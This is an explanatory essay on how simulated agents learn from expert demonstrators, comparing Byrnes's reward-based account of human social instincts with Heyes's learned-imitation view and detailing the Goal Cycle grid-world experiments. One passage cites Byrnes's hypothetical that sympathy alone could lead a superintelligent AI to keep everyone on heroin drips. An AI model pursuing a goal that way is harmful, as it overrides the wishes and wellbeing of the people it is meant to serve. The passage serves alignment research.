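# Learning from Experts in Simulated Agents: Cultural Transmission and the Problem of Separating Instinct from Copying

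## Learning from experts, and why it is hard to tell instinct from copying

Simulated agents are computer programs that perceive and act inside a virtual world. Many learn how to act there by trial and error. An agent can also learn a route, a technique or a rule of conduct by watching an expert in the same world, and in a few experiments later agents have then learned it from that agent. The expert, or demonstrator, may be a scripted program, a trained agent or a person at a keyboard, as long as it already performs the task and the learner can watch it.

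Suppose a researcher builds a simulated village and gives a child agent a built-in drive to care for others, so that it loses a little reward for as long as someone nearby is in distress. The child grows up among adults who bring food to the hungry and water to the sick, and by the end of the simulation it does the same. The drive may have made the child helpful, but a child without it might have become just as helpful by copying the adults. An observer who saw only the final behaviour could not tell the two children apart.

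The village is invented, but the same difficulty arises in real research. Social instincts are inborn reactions or motivations concerning other individuals. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025 revision), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes places the human ones in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and he proposes working out how they operate as one path towards safe artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of human ability). Aintelope, a brain-like AGI project (2022) that builds on his framework, started with a toy world, a simple learning agent and a list of more than 60 candidate instincts. Anyone who tests such a list in a society of agents will find it hard to tell instinct from copying, as in the village, because agents that live together can also learn from each other.

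### Following, imitation and culture

Social learning is learning from other agents by observing or interacting with them. A traveller who picks a restaurant because it is full of locals is learning socially. *Learning from others is good, with others is better* classifies human social learning by how information flows. A learner may attend to another person without repeating what they do, may also repeat it, or may exchange signals with a teacher in both directions. Simulations mostly leave out the teacher. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020), the experts pursue their own rewards and have no incentive to teach, so the learner has to learn by watching them.

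A learner can benefit from an expert without learning anything lasting. Following means doing well by staying close to the expert, and only while the expert is present. A tourist who follows a guide reaches every monument on the list, but might be lost the next morning without the guide.

Imitation is reproducing what an expert did, including after the expert has left, as when someone sees a dish made on television and cooks it the next evening. Psychologists often use the word more strictly. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, note that in psychology and neuroscience it means copying body movement, which requires the observer to turn the sight of someone else's motion into motion of its own. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* sets out this stricter usage, in which a child who sees a jar opened with a knife and then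 opens it with a spoon is emulating, because the child copies the result but not the means. If the sight only draws the child to the jar, and the child works out the lid by fiddling with it, this is called local enhancement. To a distant observer, all of these can look like copying.

Cultural transmission occurs when one agent acquires a skill, norm or piece of knowledge from another and keeps it after the other has gone. For example, if a colleague shows a newcomer how to use the office printer and then changes jobs, the newcomer can still print. Transmission can happen through imitation or spoken instruction.

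Cumulative culture arises when each generation improves on what it learned from the one before, as when a family recipe gets better with each cook's changes. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) sets out four requirements: a behaviour changes, others learn the changed behaviour socially, it improves performance, and these steps repeat to produce further improvements. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced, but they never refine the habit, so it fails the last requirement. Homing pigeons meet all four requirements. In an experiment by Sasaki and Biro, one bird learned a route home over 12 flights and then flew it 12 times with a naive partner. The experimenters then kept replacing the more experienced bird of the pair with a new one, over five generations. These chains ended with shorter routes than lone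 birds or fixed pairs that had flown the same journey repeatedly.

### How a simulated agent learns from reward

Most of the agents in this field learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. At each time step the agent receives an observation, usually a partial view of its surroundings, and chooses an action. The world changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that may be positive, negative or zero. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy (written π), and in current systems a neural network plays this part. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input, so as to raise the expected sum of future rewards:

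J(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here E stands for the average over many runs, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward counts for about a third as much if it arrives ten steps later. Other agents do not appear in the formula. In Ndousse and colleagues' setup, an agent has no direct access to what others observe or which actions they choose, so it must treat them as part of the environment.

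An agent of this kind can store what it learns in its weights or in its memory, and the difference matters for any claim about copying. Its weights change slowly, over many thousands of episodes (an episode is one run of the world from start to finish). Its memory, if the designer has given it one, changes from moment to moment within an episode. The agents of Bhoopchand and colleagues have to visit coloured spheres in an order that nobody tells them. The experimenters freeze the weights at test time, so an agent can store what it picks up from the expert in front of it only in memory. The village child, however, may have absorbed the adults' habits into its weights over a long upbringing. If so, it will go on helping after the researcher takes the adults away, just as a child with a working care drive would. Helping that continues after the adults leave therefore rules out following but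 not copying.

Weights also cause the opposite problem. An agent that has trained for long on a few maps may have memorised the routes, in which case its success beside an expert would not come from watching that expert. In an earlier version of the same study, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the team guarded against this with held-out tasks, which were never used to update the weights. They also used a kind of expert the agent had not trained with, a replay of a person's recorded movements.

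Researchers test what each part of such a system contributes by ablation, which means removing one part, training the agent again and comparing the results. When Bhoopchand and colleagues replaced their agent's memory with a network of equal size that had none, the agent scored zero. Such a result shows that the remaining parts are not enough without the missing one, but ablation is a poor way to divide credit among them. Suppose the care drive gave the village child its motive to help and the adults showed it how. Removing either would spoil the child's helpfulness, so each ablation taken alone would seem to identify the cause.

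### Copying as an objective and copying as a means

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning training methods, and it is easy to confuse these with imitation as a behaviour. The simplest is behaviour cloning, in which a researcher records an expert's observations and actions, then trains a network to output the same action given the same observation. Training minimises the difference between the network's action and the expert's, so the objective measures only how closely the network copies. Ndousse and colleagues point out that a developer has to choose the task, find an expert and collect the data, and that the resulting agent tends to fail in situations the recordings do not cover.

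Many systems mix copying with reward. Zhang, Mattson and Brown (2026), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train teams of simulated robots with an objective that, without its averages and a scaling factor, looks like this:

loss = −Q(o, π(o)) + α · g(o) · ‖π(o) − μ(o)‖²

The first term rewards the policy π for choosing actions at observation o that have a high estimated value Q for the team. The second penalises it for departing from μ, a policy cloned from demonstrations. The constant α sets the overall strength of the penalty, and g(o), which lies between 0 and 1, grows where the value estimates favour the cloned action, so the robot copies where copying seems useful. On two of four test tasks, the teams outperformed their demonstrator, so an agent that surpasses an expert may still have copied it.

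In social learning, as Ndousse and colleagues use the term, the objective contains no copying term. The agent is rewarded only for its own success at the task, so it learns to use an expert because doing so increases its reward, and it can learn to stop if following the expert brings little reward. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (2026), a study of agents that choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, distinguishes imitation learning, which aims to approximate the expert's behaviour closely, from social learning, which does not tie the learner to the expert's policy and can draw on partial expertise.

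*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* gives a short argument that, under some conditions, reward alone provably cannot lead an agent to attend to others. If an agent sees everything that bears on its reward, stores a separate value for every possible state, and gets a reward that the expert's behaviour does not affect, then each state already contains all the information the agent needs. What the expert does therefore makes no difference to the values the agent learns. Social learning needs hidden information that the expert's behaviour reveals, or a network that has to generalise across states. The sphere-visiting world meets both conditions, since the correct order is invisible and the three-dimensional terrain is far too varied for a table of states.

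Even then designers usually help. Ndousse and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning agents mostly ignored experts until an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective, made the network predict what it would see next. Bhoopchand and colleagues used a more specific objective, predicting where the other player is, and without it their agent treated other players as noise. Neither objective rewards copying. Still, a designer who trains an agent to keep track of its companions has built in something social, so the copying that follows can fairly be called "emergent" only with that reservation. Psychologists similarly dispute whether the human tendency to copy is inborn.

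### Specifications and the sources of social behaviour

A specification is a description of a set of social instincts exact enough to program into an agent and test. The simplest form adds a term to the reward:

total reward = task reward + w × social term

The weight w sets how much the social term counts; at zero the agent has no social drive. For the village child, the task reward might come from eating and resting, and the social term might be minus the amount of distress the child can see. This is more specific than "a drive to care for others", but it rewards the child for looking away from distress as well as for relieving it. The researcher must also decide whether remembered distress counts, whose distress counts, and whether the strength of the drive changes with age. A social instinct in an animal need not work through a reward, so a specification may instead contain a direct reaction,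 such as turning towards a face or staying near the group.

Researchers have built drives of this sort into agents and measured the effects. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) reviews work at DeepMind in which agents were given a Social Value Orientation, a preference about how rewards are distributed across a group. Populations with a mixture of orientations behaved in varied ways that matched predictions from social psychology, and their members developed particularly general and successful policies in games where private and common interests conflict. Here the built-in drive is the source of the social behaviour, or at least what the experimenters varied.

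A second source is the payoffs of the environment. Gemp and colleagues also describe self-interested agents in simple models of economic competition, which failed to discover alliances that would have benefited them. When the researchers let the agents make contracts with one another, the same kind of agent learned to form and enforce alliances. Nobody had given these agents a liking for their allies or shown them an alliance. A researcher who saw them only after training, when they kept their agreements, might well credit them with a sense of loyalty.

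Demonstrators are the remaining source, and their influence usually depends on other factors. Rewards and penalties often determine whether a learner relies on them. In the grid world of Ndousse and colleagues, agents did not come to rely on experts when wrong guesses carried no penalty. Built-in tendencies can also determine whether a learner uses demonstrators. The simulated animals in *The evolution of social learning mechanisms and cultural phenomena in group foragers* tend to move in groups, and this alone brings them to places where others are feeding, where they handle the same food. The modellers did not program this effect, called local enhancement; it appeared as soon as the foragers grouped. In such a model, we cannot cleanly attribute a forager's diet to either instinct or others, because the instinct works by exposing the forager to others. The care drive in the village might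 do the same by keeping the child close to people in trouble, and so to the adults who come to help them.

A test of copying therefore needs a case in which no other source would favor the expert's choice. In the sphere-visiting world, every task has two correct orders, one the reverse of the other, that are equally hard and equally rewarding. The expert demonstrates only one, and the agent consistently took the expert's direction, both beside the expert and after it had gone. The payoffs gave no reason to prefer that direction, and the experimenters had chosen it at random, so the preference must have come from the expert. The mere presence of a companion could not have produced it. Helping the sick has no equally rewarding alternative of this kind. The child's drive and the adults' example both favor helping, so the child's behavior doesn't show which one caused it. To separate them, the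 researcher has to find or create a case in which the drive and the example favor different acts, for instance by raising the same child among adults who walk past the sick.

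## Whether the tendency to copy others is inborn

Researchers could not raise a child among adults who ignore the sick to find out where its kindness comes from. To study whether people are born with a tendency to copy, they have to draw on newborns, training experiments with adults, animals and theories of the brain. Copying requires both the ability to reproduce an observed action and a motive to do so, and either could be inborn without the other. Steven Byrnes has written mainly about the motive, which he traces to inborn drives. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has written mainly about the ability, which she argues children learn.

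### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and he estimates that it makes up more than nine tenths of the human brain. It starts with random settings, like an untrained neural network, and learns everything from experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the social instincts and other reactions and drives that the genome specifies, such as hunger and aversion to pain. It also sends the Learning Subsystem its rewards. A squirrel and a person might therefore learn very different things with similar learning algorithms, because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the person's rewards social status. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) connects steering to the worm-like ancestor of modern animals, whose simple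 nervous system could already turn it towards food and away from enemies.

Some inborn reactions are easy to explain on this picture. A mouse runs when a dark shape expands above it, and the genome can wire a crude detector for such shapes directly to the running circuit. A reaction to a friend's sadness is harder to explain. We may learn of the sadness from a slammed door, a short reply or a third person's remark, and the concept "my friend is sad" exists only in the Learning Subsystem, as one unlabelled pattern among a vast number. The genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will store it. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. His example in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* is an acquaintance, Rita, whose comment about politics implies that she thinks he is stupid. Something in his brainstem or hypothalamus has to react to that, although it has no information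 about Rita or politics. Learning alone cannot solve the problem, because a learning algorithm needs some signal that indicates when it has found the right pattern.

The problem may have more than one solution. *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* (2024) gives a proof of concept in which researchers can detect a concept they specified beforehand in a newly trained network, even though the network can learn from any kind of input. The paper also suggests that social acceptance might not need such a mechanism. An infant might notice that friendly faces go with food, and come to want friendliness because it wants to eat.

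### How a drive could respond to someone else's feelings

Byrnes proposed his own solution in 2024 and revised it in May 2026. In the current version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), the solution has four components.

Byrnes's account starts with crude detectors in the brainstem that respond to signs of other members of the species, such as faces, voices and touch. When one fires, it triggers a fast, involuntary shift of attention, comparable to a startle, which he now calls the social attention reflex. He is confident that such detectors exist because nearly all animals behave differently towards their own kind.

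Short-term predictors are small circuits that learn which thoughts tend to accompany a given brainstem reaction. Someone who has often jumped at spiders will also tense up on hearing that one is behind them. In the same way, the social attention reflex can fire when someone thinks of an absent friend.

The third ingredient restricts when a predictor learns. Byrnes describes one that updates only while a person is paying attention to the state of their own body, so it learns which of their concepts go with, say, displeasure. A reader absorbed in a novel about a furious hero has the concept of rage active without being angry. The predictor still produces an output at such moments, but it does not learn from them.

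These parts combine when the person meets a friend. The social attention reflex briefly turns attention away from the person's own bodily feelings. Their concepts of feelings are then no longer tied to their own body, so they change to fit the rest of the thought, which is about the friend. If the friend's slumped shoulders bring sadness to mind, the predictor signals displeasure. Because the reflex is active, the Steering Subsystem treats that signal as information about the friend. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It lasts a fraction of a second and need not involve imagining the friend's point of view.

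People learn to link slumped shoulders with sadness, perhaps from their own sad days. In a reply to a reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes doubts that inborn responses to facial expressions are the main explanation, partly because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions.

He then describes a circuit that turns the signal into a motive. In simplified form it amounts to a product:

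reward from another's feeling ≈ a × f × p

Here p is the pleasure the other person seems to feel, negative if they seem to be suffering. The factor f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is the person's own arousal, which rises when an encounter feels important. The circuit produces compassion toward a friend and spite toward an enemy. Byrnes gives the circuit as a diagram and does not think arousal acts only as a multiplier, since very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

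Byrnes argues that the same circuit makes people want to be liked. It responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact or speaks to us, when that person is usually thinking about us. We therefore get most of the reward when others seem pleased with us. Byrnes derives both status-seeking and norm-following from this drive, which gives people a reason to act like the companions they admire.

Byrnes regards the two subsystems and the early ingredients as solid, but the particular instincts as speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has located the circuit. He cites an experiment in which rats released trapped companions only when they felt friendly towards them, but admits that something simpler, such as an inborn liking for another rat's happy squeak, could explain it. The circuit also seems to reward looking away from a suffering friend, as the village child's care drive did.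 Byrnes accepts that people sometimes do this, and mentions workers who burn out from helping traumatised clients. He thinks the real puzzle is why people don't do it all the time.

Even if the proposal is right, a child still has to learn a great deal from experience, including what sadness looks like and who is a friend. Byrnes suggests that people who bring good things, such as food, tend to become friends. Two children with identical circuits could therefore grow up caring about different people and showing it in different ways.

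### Wanting to copy

In *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on the difficulty of making future AI safe, Byrnes claims that humans imitate other humans "because they want to". This desire may be unconscious or indirect, but he holds that it always comes from reward. He contrasts this with a language model in its initial training on text, where seeing which letter comes next directly trains the model to produce that letter. A person who watches someone else receives sights and sounds, and there is no simple way to convert these into the muscle commands needed to copy the action.

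He distinguishes two reasons for wanting to copy. The first is that someone has shown me how to get something I already wanted. If I want an apple and see you take one from the cabinet, I go to the same cabinet. The second is that admiration can give me a new desire. If the admired children at school take up skateboarding, I may start to want a skateboard although I had no interest in one before. If somebody I despise takes it up, I may want one less.

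Only the skateboard case needs a social instinct. Byrnes imagines an observer with no social drives who sees a man called Ahmed in a queue. The observer learns that people who stand there get ice cream and that nobody objects, which is a reason to join only if they like ice cream. Most people would also feel some pity or scorn for Ahmed, or a sense of what one ought to do, and Byrnes attributes these reactions to inborn drives.

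It can be hard to tell which kind of desire someone has. *Foom & Doom 2* says little about this, but in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* Byrnes describes two children who take pride in knowing everything about Disney princesses. One admires older children who care about such knowledge and the other simply loves the films, but they could behave identically.

The claim that reward lies behind *all* imitation is difficult to refute, because if wants can be unconscious and indirect, we can find one behind almost any act of copying. The more informative part of the claim is that learners should copy more when they value the result more and when they think more highly of the person they are copying. Yet even a clear preference for copying admired people would not show that admiration is inborn, because a child could learn that preference by getting good results from copying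 capable people.

### Heyes's cognitive gadgets

Heyes set out her theory in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018). As Gerrans (2023) explains in *Cecelia Heyes's Cognitive Gadgets*, Heyes agrees with evolutionary psychologists that adults have specialised mental abilities, but denies that genes specify them. General learning processes build these abilities in each child from what the culture supplies. Her main example is reading. Skilled readers have dedicated brain circuitry for it, but people develop that circuitry only where somebody teaches them to read, so having dedicated circuitry doesn't show that an ability is inborn.

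She extends the argument to language, understanding other minds, and imitation. In her view, a newborn needs only a slight bias towards faces and purposeful movement, pleasure in touch and tone of voice, and a general capacity to learn associations.

To imitate an action, an infant must match the sight of it to the movement that produces it, which psychologists call the correspondence problem. Heyes proposes that infants learn this match because they often experience the two together. Farmer, Ciaunica and Hamilton (2018), in *The functions of imitative behaviour in humans*, report that four-month-olds spend about 40 per cent of their waking time looking at their own hands. Babies also hear the sounds they make. Faces are more difficult, since babies cannot see their own. But parents imitate their infants about once a minute on average, so a baby who opens its mouth will often see a mouth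 open in response, which helps it learn to copy faces.

If infants need face-to-face experience to learn to imitate faces, as Heyes thinks, differences in upbringing might affect how well children imitate them. The studies that Farmer and colleagues review found that German mothers try to keep up cheerful exchanges with their babies, while Gusii mothers in Kenya try to keep theirs calm. Yet mothers in all the cultures studied engaged their babies face to face. The prediction is hard to check because almost every infant gets some of this experience.

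### What newborns and retrained adults show

For a long time the best evidence for inborn imitation came from newborns. In 1983 Meltzoff and Moore reported that babies only days old stuck out their tongues when an adult did. If that were imitation, the babies could hardly have learned it. But in 2016 Oostenbroek and colleagues followed a large sample of infants over time and found no convincing evidence that newborns copied faces, hand movements or sounds. As Gerrans notes, babies stick out their tongues when they are excited, and seeing a nearby face do the same excites them.

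Experiments with adults also point towards learning. Catmur, Walsh and Heyes had volunteers move their index finger while watching someone move a little finger, and the other way round. After this training, the volunteers' motor systems responded more strongly to the mismatched finger than to the matching one. Some mirror neurons, cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees the action, also fire at the sound of a food container opening. This suggests that they come to respond to whatever regularly accompanies an action, rather than being built for copying. Farmer and colleagues conclude that general learning is the main origin of imitation, and suggest that a baby surrounded by adults who answered its hand movements with foot movements would grow up tending to make the same mismatch.

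These findings do not settle the question for everyone. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, takes "innate" to mean "unlearned" and notes that an unlearned trait can change. We are born disliking bitter tastes, for example, yet many of us come to enjoy them. Retraining therefore shows that adults can change how they match what they see to their own movements, but not how that matching began. Unlearned abilities may also mature after birth, so even if newborns do not imitate, the ability could still be inborn and appear later. Still, the newborn result removes the evidence that would have been hardest to explain by learning.

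Carruthers looks for three kinds of evidence that a trait is inborn: that it would have helped our ancestors, that it appears in people everywhere, and that it emerges early with little chance to learn it. He argues that humans have inborn adaptations for culture, including learning biases and emotional mechanisms that let them quickly take on their group's values. He aims to make the strongest scientific case for innateness and says little about the arguments against it, so his book is best read as advocacy. His animal examples weaken the idea that association explains all learning. A desert ant that has wandered for food can walk straight home because it keeps a running tally of its direction and distance from the nest. This is specialised learning, but it isn't direct evidence about imitation.

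Heyes and Carruthers both accept that infants are born with some biases, but they differ over how much is built into those biases. Farmer and colleagues also report a predisposition towards faces. A bias of that kind only puts a child in a good position to learn from people, whereas an emotional mechanism for absorbing values affects what the child will come to care about.

Byrnes's drive to feel liked belongs to this richer kind. His case for it in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* includes all three of Carruthers's kinds of evidence. Well-liked people get help and deference, the desire seems to exist in every culture, and children crave admiration very young, even when it brings them nothing. He says he would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him. Most of this is everyday observation, and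 a desire learned for its benefits could persist without them. Children could have learned to want admiration, since friendly adults have been feeding them for a long time by the time they crave it. Byrnes also argues that the desire varies between people, as sensitivity to pain does, and is nearly absent in some psychopaths, which to him suggests an inborn drive. But variation doesn't show that a trait is inborn, since people also differ enormously in how well they read, which is a learned skill.

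### Chicks, kindness and immersion

A reader of *Foom & Doom 2* argued Heyes's side to Byrnes in an online discussion. The reader doubted that reward lies behind all imitation and offered object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight, as a counterexample. The reader argued that infants acquire it at around eight to twelve months by living among adults who treat objects as permanent, not because it is useful to them. Children absorb the assumptions built into their language in the same way. If kindness also spreads like this, it might be sturdier than a reward-based theory would suggest. The reader asked how anyone could tell learning through reward from absorption through immersion.

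Byrnes asked what evidence could show that infants get object permanence from culture, since no child has grown up among adults who lack it. He also pointed to a controlled-rearing experiment with chicks, which he described in a 2024 post, *Woods' new preprint on object permanence*. The chicks hatched in darkness and then lived among video screens, so the experimenters controlled all the light that reached their eyes. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) found, in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, that the chicks behaved as if hidden objects still existed. The chicks could not have got this expectation from culture, because they had never met another animal. Nor was assuming that objects persist a good way to predict what would happen in the world they grew up in.

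After this study, object permanence, the reader's main example, is no longer a clear case of cultural absorption, though human infants might still acquire it differently from chicks. The study provides no evidence about kindness. It also doesn't support the claim that reward drives imitation, because the chicks were not imitating anybody. Justin Wood, who leads this research, prefers "both" to "either" on nature and nurture, according to the host of the Brain Inspired podcast.

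Byrnes replied that kindness cannot be a default assumption, because in no culture are people kind only because it has never occurred to them to be mean. Each kind act is therefore a choice, and people choose according to what they want. This is a good argument against the idea that children fail to imagine the alternative. It is less convincing for customs that people rarely notice, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, where many may never consider doing otherwise. Immersion could also influence a choice without hiding the alternatives, since a child who has seen a thousand people help may think of helping first.

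The reader conceded that motivation comes from the Steering Subsystem, but suggested that early imitation might shape that system and so produce social drives that are partly cultural. Byrnes's theory leaves some room for this, since experience determines whom a person regards as a friend. In his account, the brain's model of the world also learns by prediction, without needing reward, so a child can learn how people behave simply by watching them. He and the reader disagree about whether watching alone can make the child want to behave that way.

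### A drive without examples, and examples without a drive

Suppose the village child has a working care drive and grows up among people who fall ill, but never sees anyone help them. On Byrnes's account, it would still want the sick to feel better and would look for ways to help by trial and error, though it might find strange ones. He warns in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that human drives may not produce human behaviour in an agent without a human body, culture and upbringing, and that sympathy alone could lead a superintelligent AI to keep everyone on heroin drips. If the child grew up alone, the drive would presumably have nothing to respond to.

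Heyes can accept that a reward for relieving distress would teach the child to relieve it, since general learning can use any reward. Under her theory, when an expert finally arrives, the child could probably copy hand movements, because it has watched its own hands for years. It should struggle to copy facial expressions, however much it cares about the expert, because nobody has ever imitated its face.

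If a child without the drive grew up among helpful adults, Byrnes would expect it to treat them as a source of information, like the observer of Ahmed's queue. It would learn how to help, and would help when that served some other purpose. The DeepMind team's claim that agents can learn to imitate from their own reward alone fits both this expectation and Heyes's emphasis on general learning. If the adults talked to the child and imitated it, Heyes would expect it to become a capable imitator and to learn to understand other minds. Gerrans presents Heyes's theory as one about abilities, which does not settle whether the child would also come to care. The reader who wrote to Byrnes would expect the child to become kind through immersion.

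To compare these expectations, the researcher could set up situations where helping leaves the child worse off, remove the adults, and watch what the child does when nobody can reward or blame it. A short test might not be enough, because Byrnes could accept that a habit of helping, once rewarded, would last for a while. On his account, the habit should fade as the child learns that helping no longer benefits it, whereas kindness absorbed through immersion should persist.

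## Goal Cycle: learning to follow experts in a grid world

In 2021, Ndousse and colleagues trained simulated agents beside experts in a small grid world called Goal Cycle. They ran into the problem that agents that always have experts around might never learn to act without them. Whether the agents learned from the experts depended on how the team designed the world and on one addition to the training.

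### The hidden order and the colour of success

Goal Cycle takes place on a 13 by 13 grid of tiles. At the start of each episode, the program randomly places obstacles and three goal tiles. The goals look identical but have a hidden order, and agents earn reward by visiting them repeatedly in that order until the episode ends. Because the layout is new each time, an agent cannot memorise the route. It sees only the 7 by 7 tiles nearest to it, as a small image, and it moves by turning left, turning right or stepping forward.

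An agent always gets +1 for the first goal it reaches. After that, it gets +1 for the next goal in the order and −1.5 for a wrong one. Three goals have only two possible cyclic orders, so an agent on its first goal has an even chance of guessing the next one, and the guess earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25 on average. A skilled agent should guess anyway, because one guess reveals the order and the agent can then collect reward on every later lap. A beginner that keeps making mistakes keeps losing reward, so it learns to touch one goal and avoid the rest.

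The experts would have had the same trouble, so the team trained them with a small penalty and raised it step by step. Two experts usually shared the grid with one novice. The experts had to find the order by trial in each episode. In earlier work by Borsa and colleagues (2019), novices did better than solitary learners only when a scripted expert used information that the novices could not see.

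People and some animals prefer to learn from individuals who seem successful, a tendency known as prestige bias. To make it possible for the agents to do the same, the team had each agent's colour change with its recent rewards:

colour = σ(c) × blue + (1 − σ(c)) × red

The sigmoid function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and c is the agent's prestige. After a step that brings reward r, the program updates it like this:

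c ← 0.99 × c + r, if r is zero or positive
c ← 0, if r is negative

Three rewards in quick succession bring c close to 3 and make the agent about 95 per cent blue. Without further reward, c halves in about 70 steps, and a single penalty resets it to zero. The paper describes an agent without prestige as red, although the formula as written would make it an even mix of red and blue, since σ(0) is one half. The 2020 version of the paper, *Learning Social Learning* by Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, adds that agents can also see their own colour, so turning red shows an agent that its last goal was wrong. Agents cannot fake their colour, so it is a more reliable guide to skill than most of the cues available to a human child.

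### Why a demonstration without reward has no effect

Ndousse and colleagues use a simpler world to explain the difficulty. In it, an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal behind it, and is rewarded only for reaching the goal. A novice is unlikely to open the door by accident, so seeing an expert open it would be very useful.

The team trained its agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which belongs to a family called policy-gradient methods. In their basic form, these methods change the network's weights θ in the direction

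∇J(θ) = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × Rₜ

The first factor is the change in the weights that would make the agent's own action at step t more likely. The second, Rₜ, is the discounted reward the agent collected after that step, so actions that led to a lot of reward become more likely. The expert's actions do not appear in the sum. Suppose the novice watches the expert open the door but does not reach the goal itself in that episode. Every Rₜ is zero, so every term in the sum is zero and the weights don't change, even though the open door appeared in the novice's input.

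Methods that estimate the value of each action have much the same problem. They move the estimate Q(s, a), the expected future reward for taking action a in state s, towards this target:

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available there. Until the agent earns a reward, r is zero and its estimates shrink towards zero, so the target for the open-door state is 0 + γ × 0 = 0. A network that outputs zero for everything meets that target without representing doors. The network's random initial values briefly link one state to the next, but the effect fades as they shrink.

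Goal Cycle doesn't quite match this example, since every agent earns +1 at its first goal. But if the agent then stays off the other goals, Rₜ is zero for the rest of the episode, when it could be watching the experts.

### Predicting the next observation

The team's remedy was to add layers to the network that predict the next image from the current observations and the agent's own action. The auxiliary loss is the average size of the error:

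auxiliary loss = average over t of | sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁ |

Here ŝₜ₊₁ is the predicted image and sₜ₊₁ is the actual next image. If an expert opens a door and the network did not predict it, the error is large, and training changes the weights to reduce it whether or not anyone earned a reward. The prediction layers share most of the network with the policy, so the policy can also use what the network learns about doors and experts. To predict an image that contains an expert, the network has to anticipate the expert's next move, although it receives no labels showing which pixels belong to an agent.

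To test whether prediction itself mattered, the team also trained agents to reproduce the current image instead of the next one. This trains the network to represent what it sees, but not to predict how the world or the experts will change.

### Letting the experts pay

The team trained agents five times in each condition, each time with a different random seed for the starting weights and episodes. Agents that trained alone with the predictive loss all learned to visit one goal and stop, for a return of 1. Agents that trained beside experts without an auxiliary loss did no better.

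Most seeds with the predictive loss ended up scoring higher than the experts, and agents that reproduced the current image scored in between. In the 2020 version, Ndousse and colleagues reported that four of five seeds beat the experts. A caption in the 2021 version gives the same count for the reconstruction loss. This looks like a mistake, because the predictive loss has the better results in the main text.

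Each seed either reached expert level or failed almost completely, so an average would describe neither group. The team left out confidence intervals because the usual ones assume normally distributed results. Five runs are too few to say how often the method works, but all ten runs that lacked either the experts or the loss got stuck at one goal.

The successful novices beat the experts by letting the experts explore. A novice waits while an expert tries the goals and takes the penalty for any mistake, then follows once the expert has found the right order. Most of the novices also beat agents trained by behaviour cloning. A clone does what the expert would do, presumably including the guesses that lead to penalties.

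Imperfect experts were still useful. Novices that trained beside them did better than solitary agents, but only one seed in five surpassed its experts.

### New worlds with new experts

The team then placed the agents in three new worlds without further training. The first was Goal Cycle with four goals, which has six possible orders instead of two. The others were Four Rooms, a 17 by 17 grid, and Maze, a 19 by 19 grid. In both, walls hide a single goal and the agent has limited time to find it. Each world had experts who could solve it.

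The social learners followed these unfamiliar experts and did well. The three-goal experts, which had never needed to follow anyone, kept visiting goals in the wrong order in the four-goal version and earned large negative scores. The clones did worse than those experts in all three worlds. Following also worked in the Maze when two randomly moving agents accompanied the experts.

These comparisons favour the social learners in some ways. The solitary agents were easy to beat because they had only learned to stop after one goal. The 2020 version also averaged the best three of five seeds, which leaves out some of the failures, whereas the 2021 version shows every seed. More importantly, the social learners' skill consisted largely of going where a competent agent goes, which helps little in a world without competent agents.

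### Dependence after half a million episodes

The team followed the agent from one successful seed through training and regularly tested it alone. Early on, it could solve the three-goal task without experts, which no agent trained alone ever managed. It had therefore learned a skill while training with experts that it could use without them, which counts as cultural transmission.

After about 500,000 episodes, the agent began to lose the skill. Its score when alone fell, while its score beside experts kept rising. It followed experts when they were present and avoided exploring when they were absent. Every training episode contained experts who would find the order for it, so it had no need to explore.

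To counter this, the team continued training the agent from about 500,000 episodes with a mixture of 75 per cent solo episodes and 25 per cent social ones. The agent could still solve the task alone, and it followed experts when they were present about as well as the agent trained only in social episodes. In solo tests, it also outscored agents that had only trained alone. Because it already had the solo skill when the mixture began, the result shows that solo practice can preserve a skill learned in social episodes, but not that the same mixture would have produced the skill from the start. The team tried few such schedules and left the question to later research.

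In these tests the experts were either present for a whole episode or absent. Since the order is new in every episode, a solo test cannot show whether an agent would remember an order it had just watched. Testing this memory requires removing the expert partway through an episode, as the DeepMind team later did in GoalCycle3D, a three-dimensional successor.

### How far the copying was emergent

The team chose the penalty and the colours to encourage copying, which, like the predictive loss, is a reason to qualify the word "emergent" in the paper's title. With the penalty set to zero, the novices learned solitary policies much like those of the experts. The effect of the colours is less clear, because Ndousse and colleagues leave to future research how agents would judge each other's skill without them.

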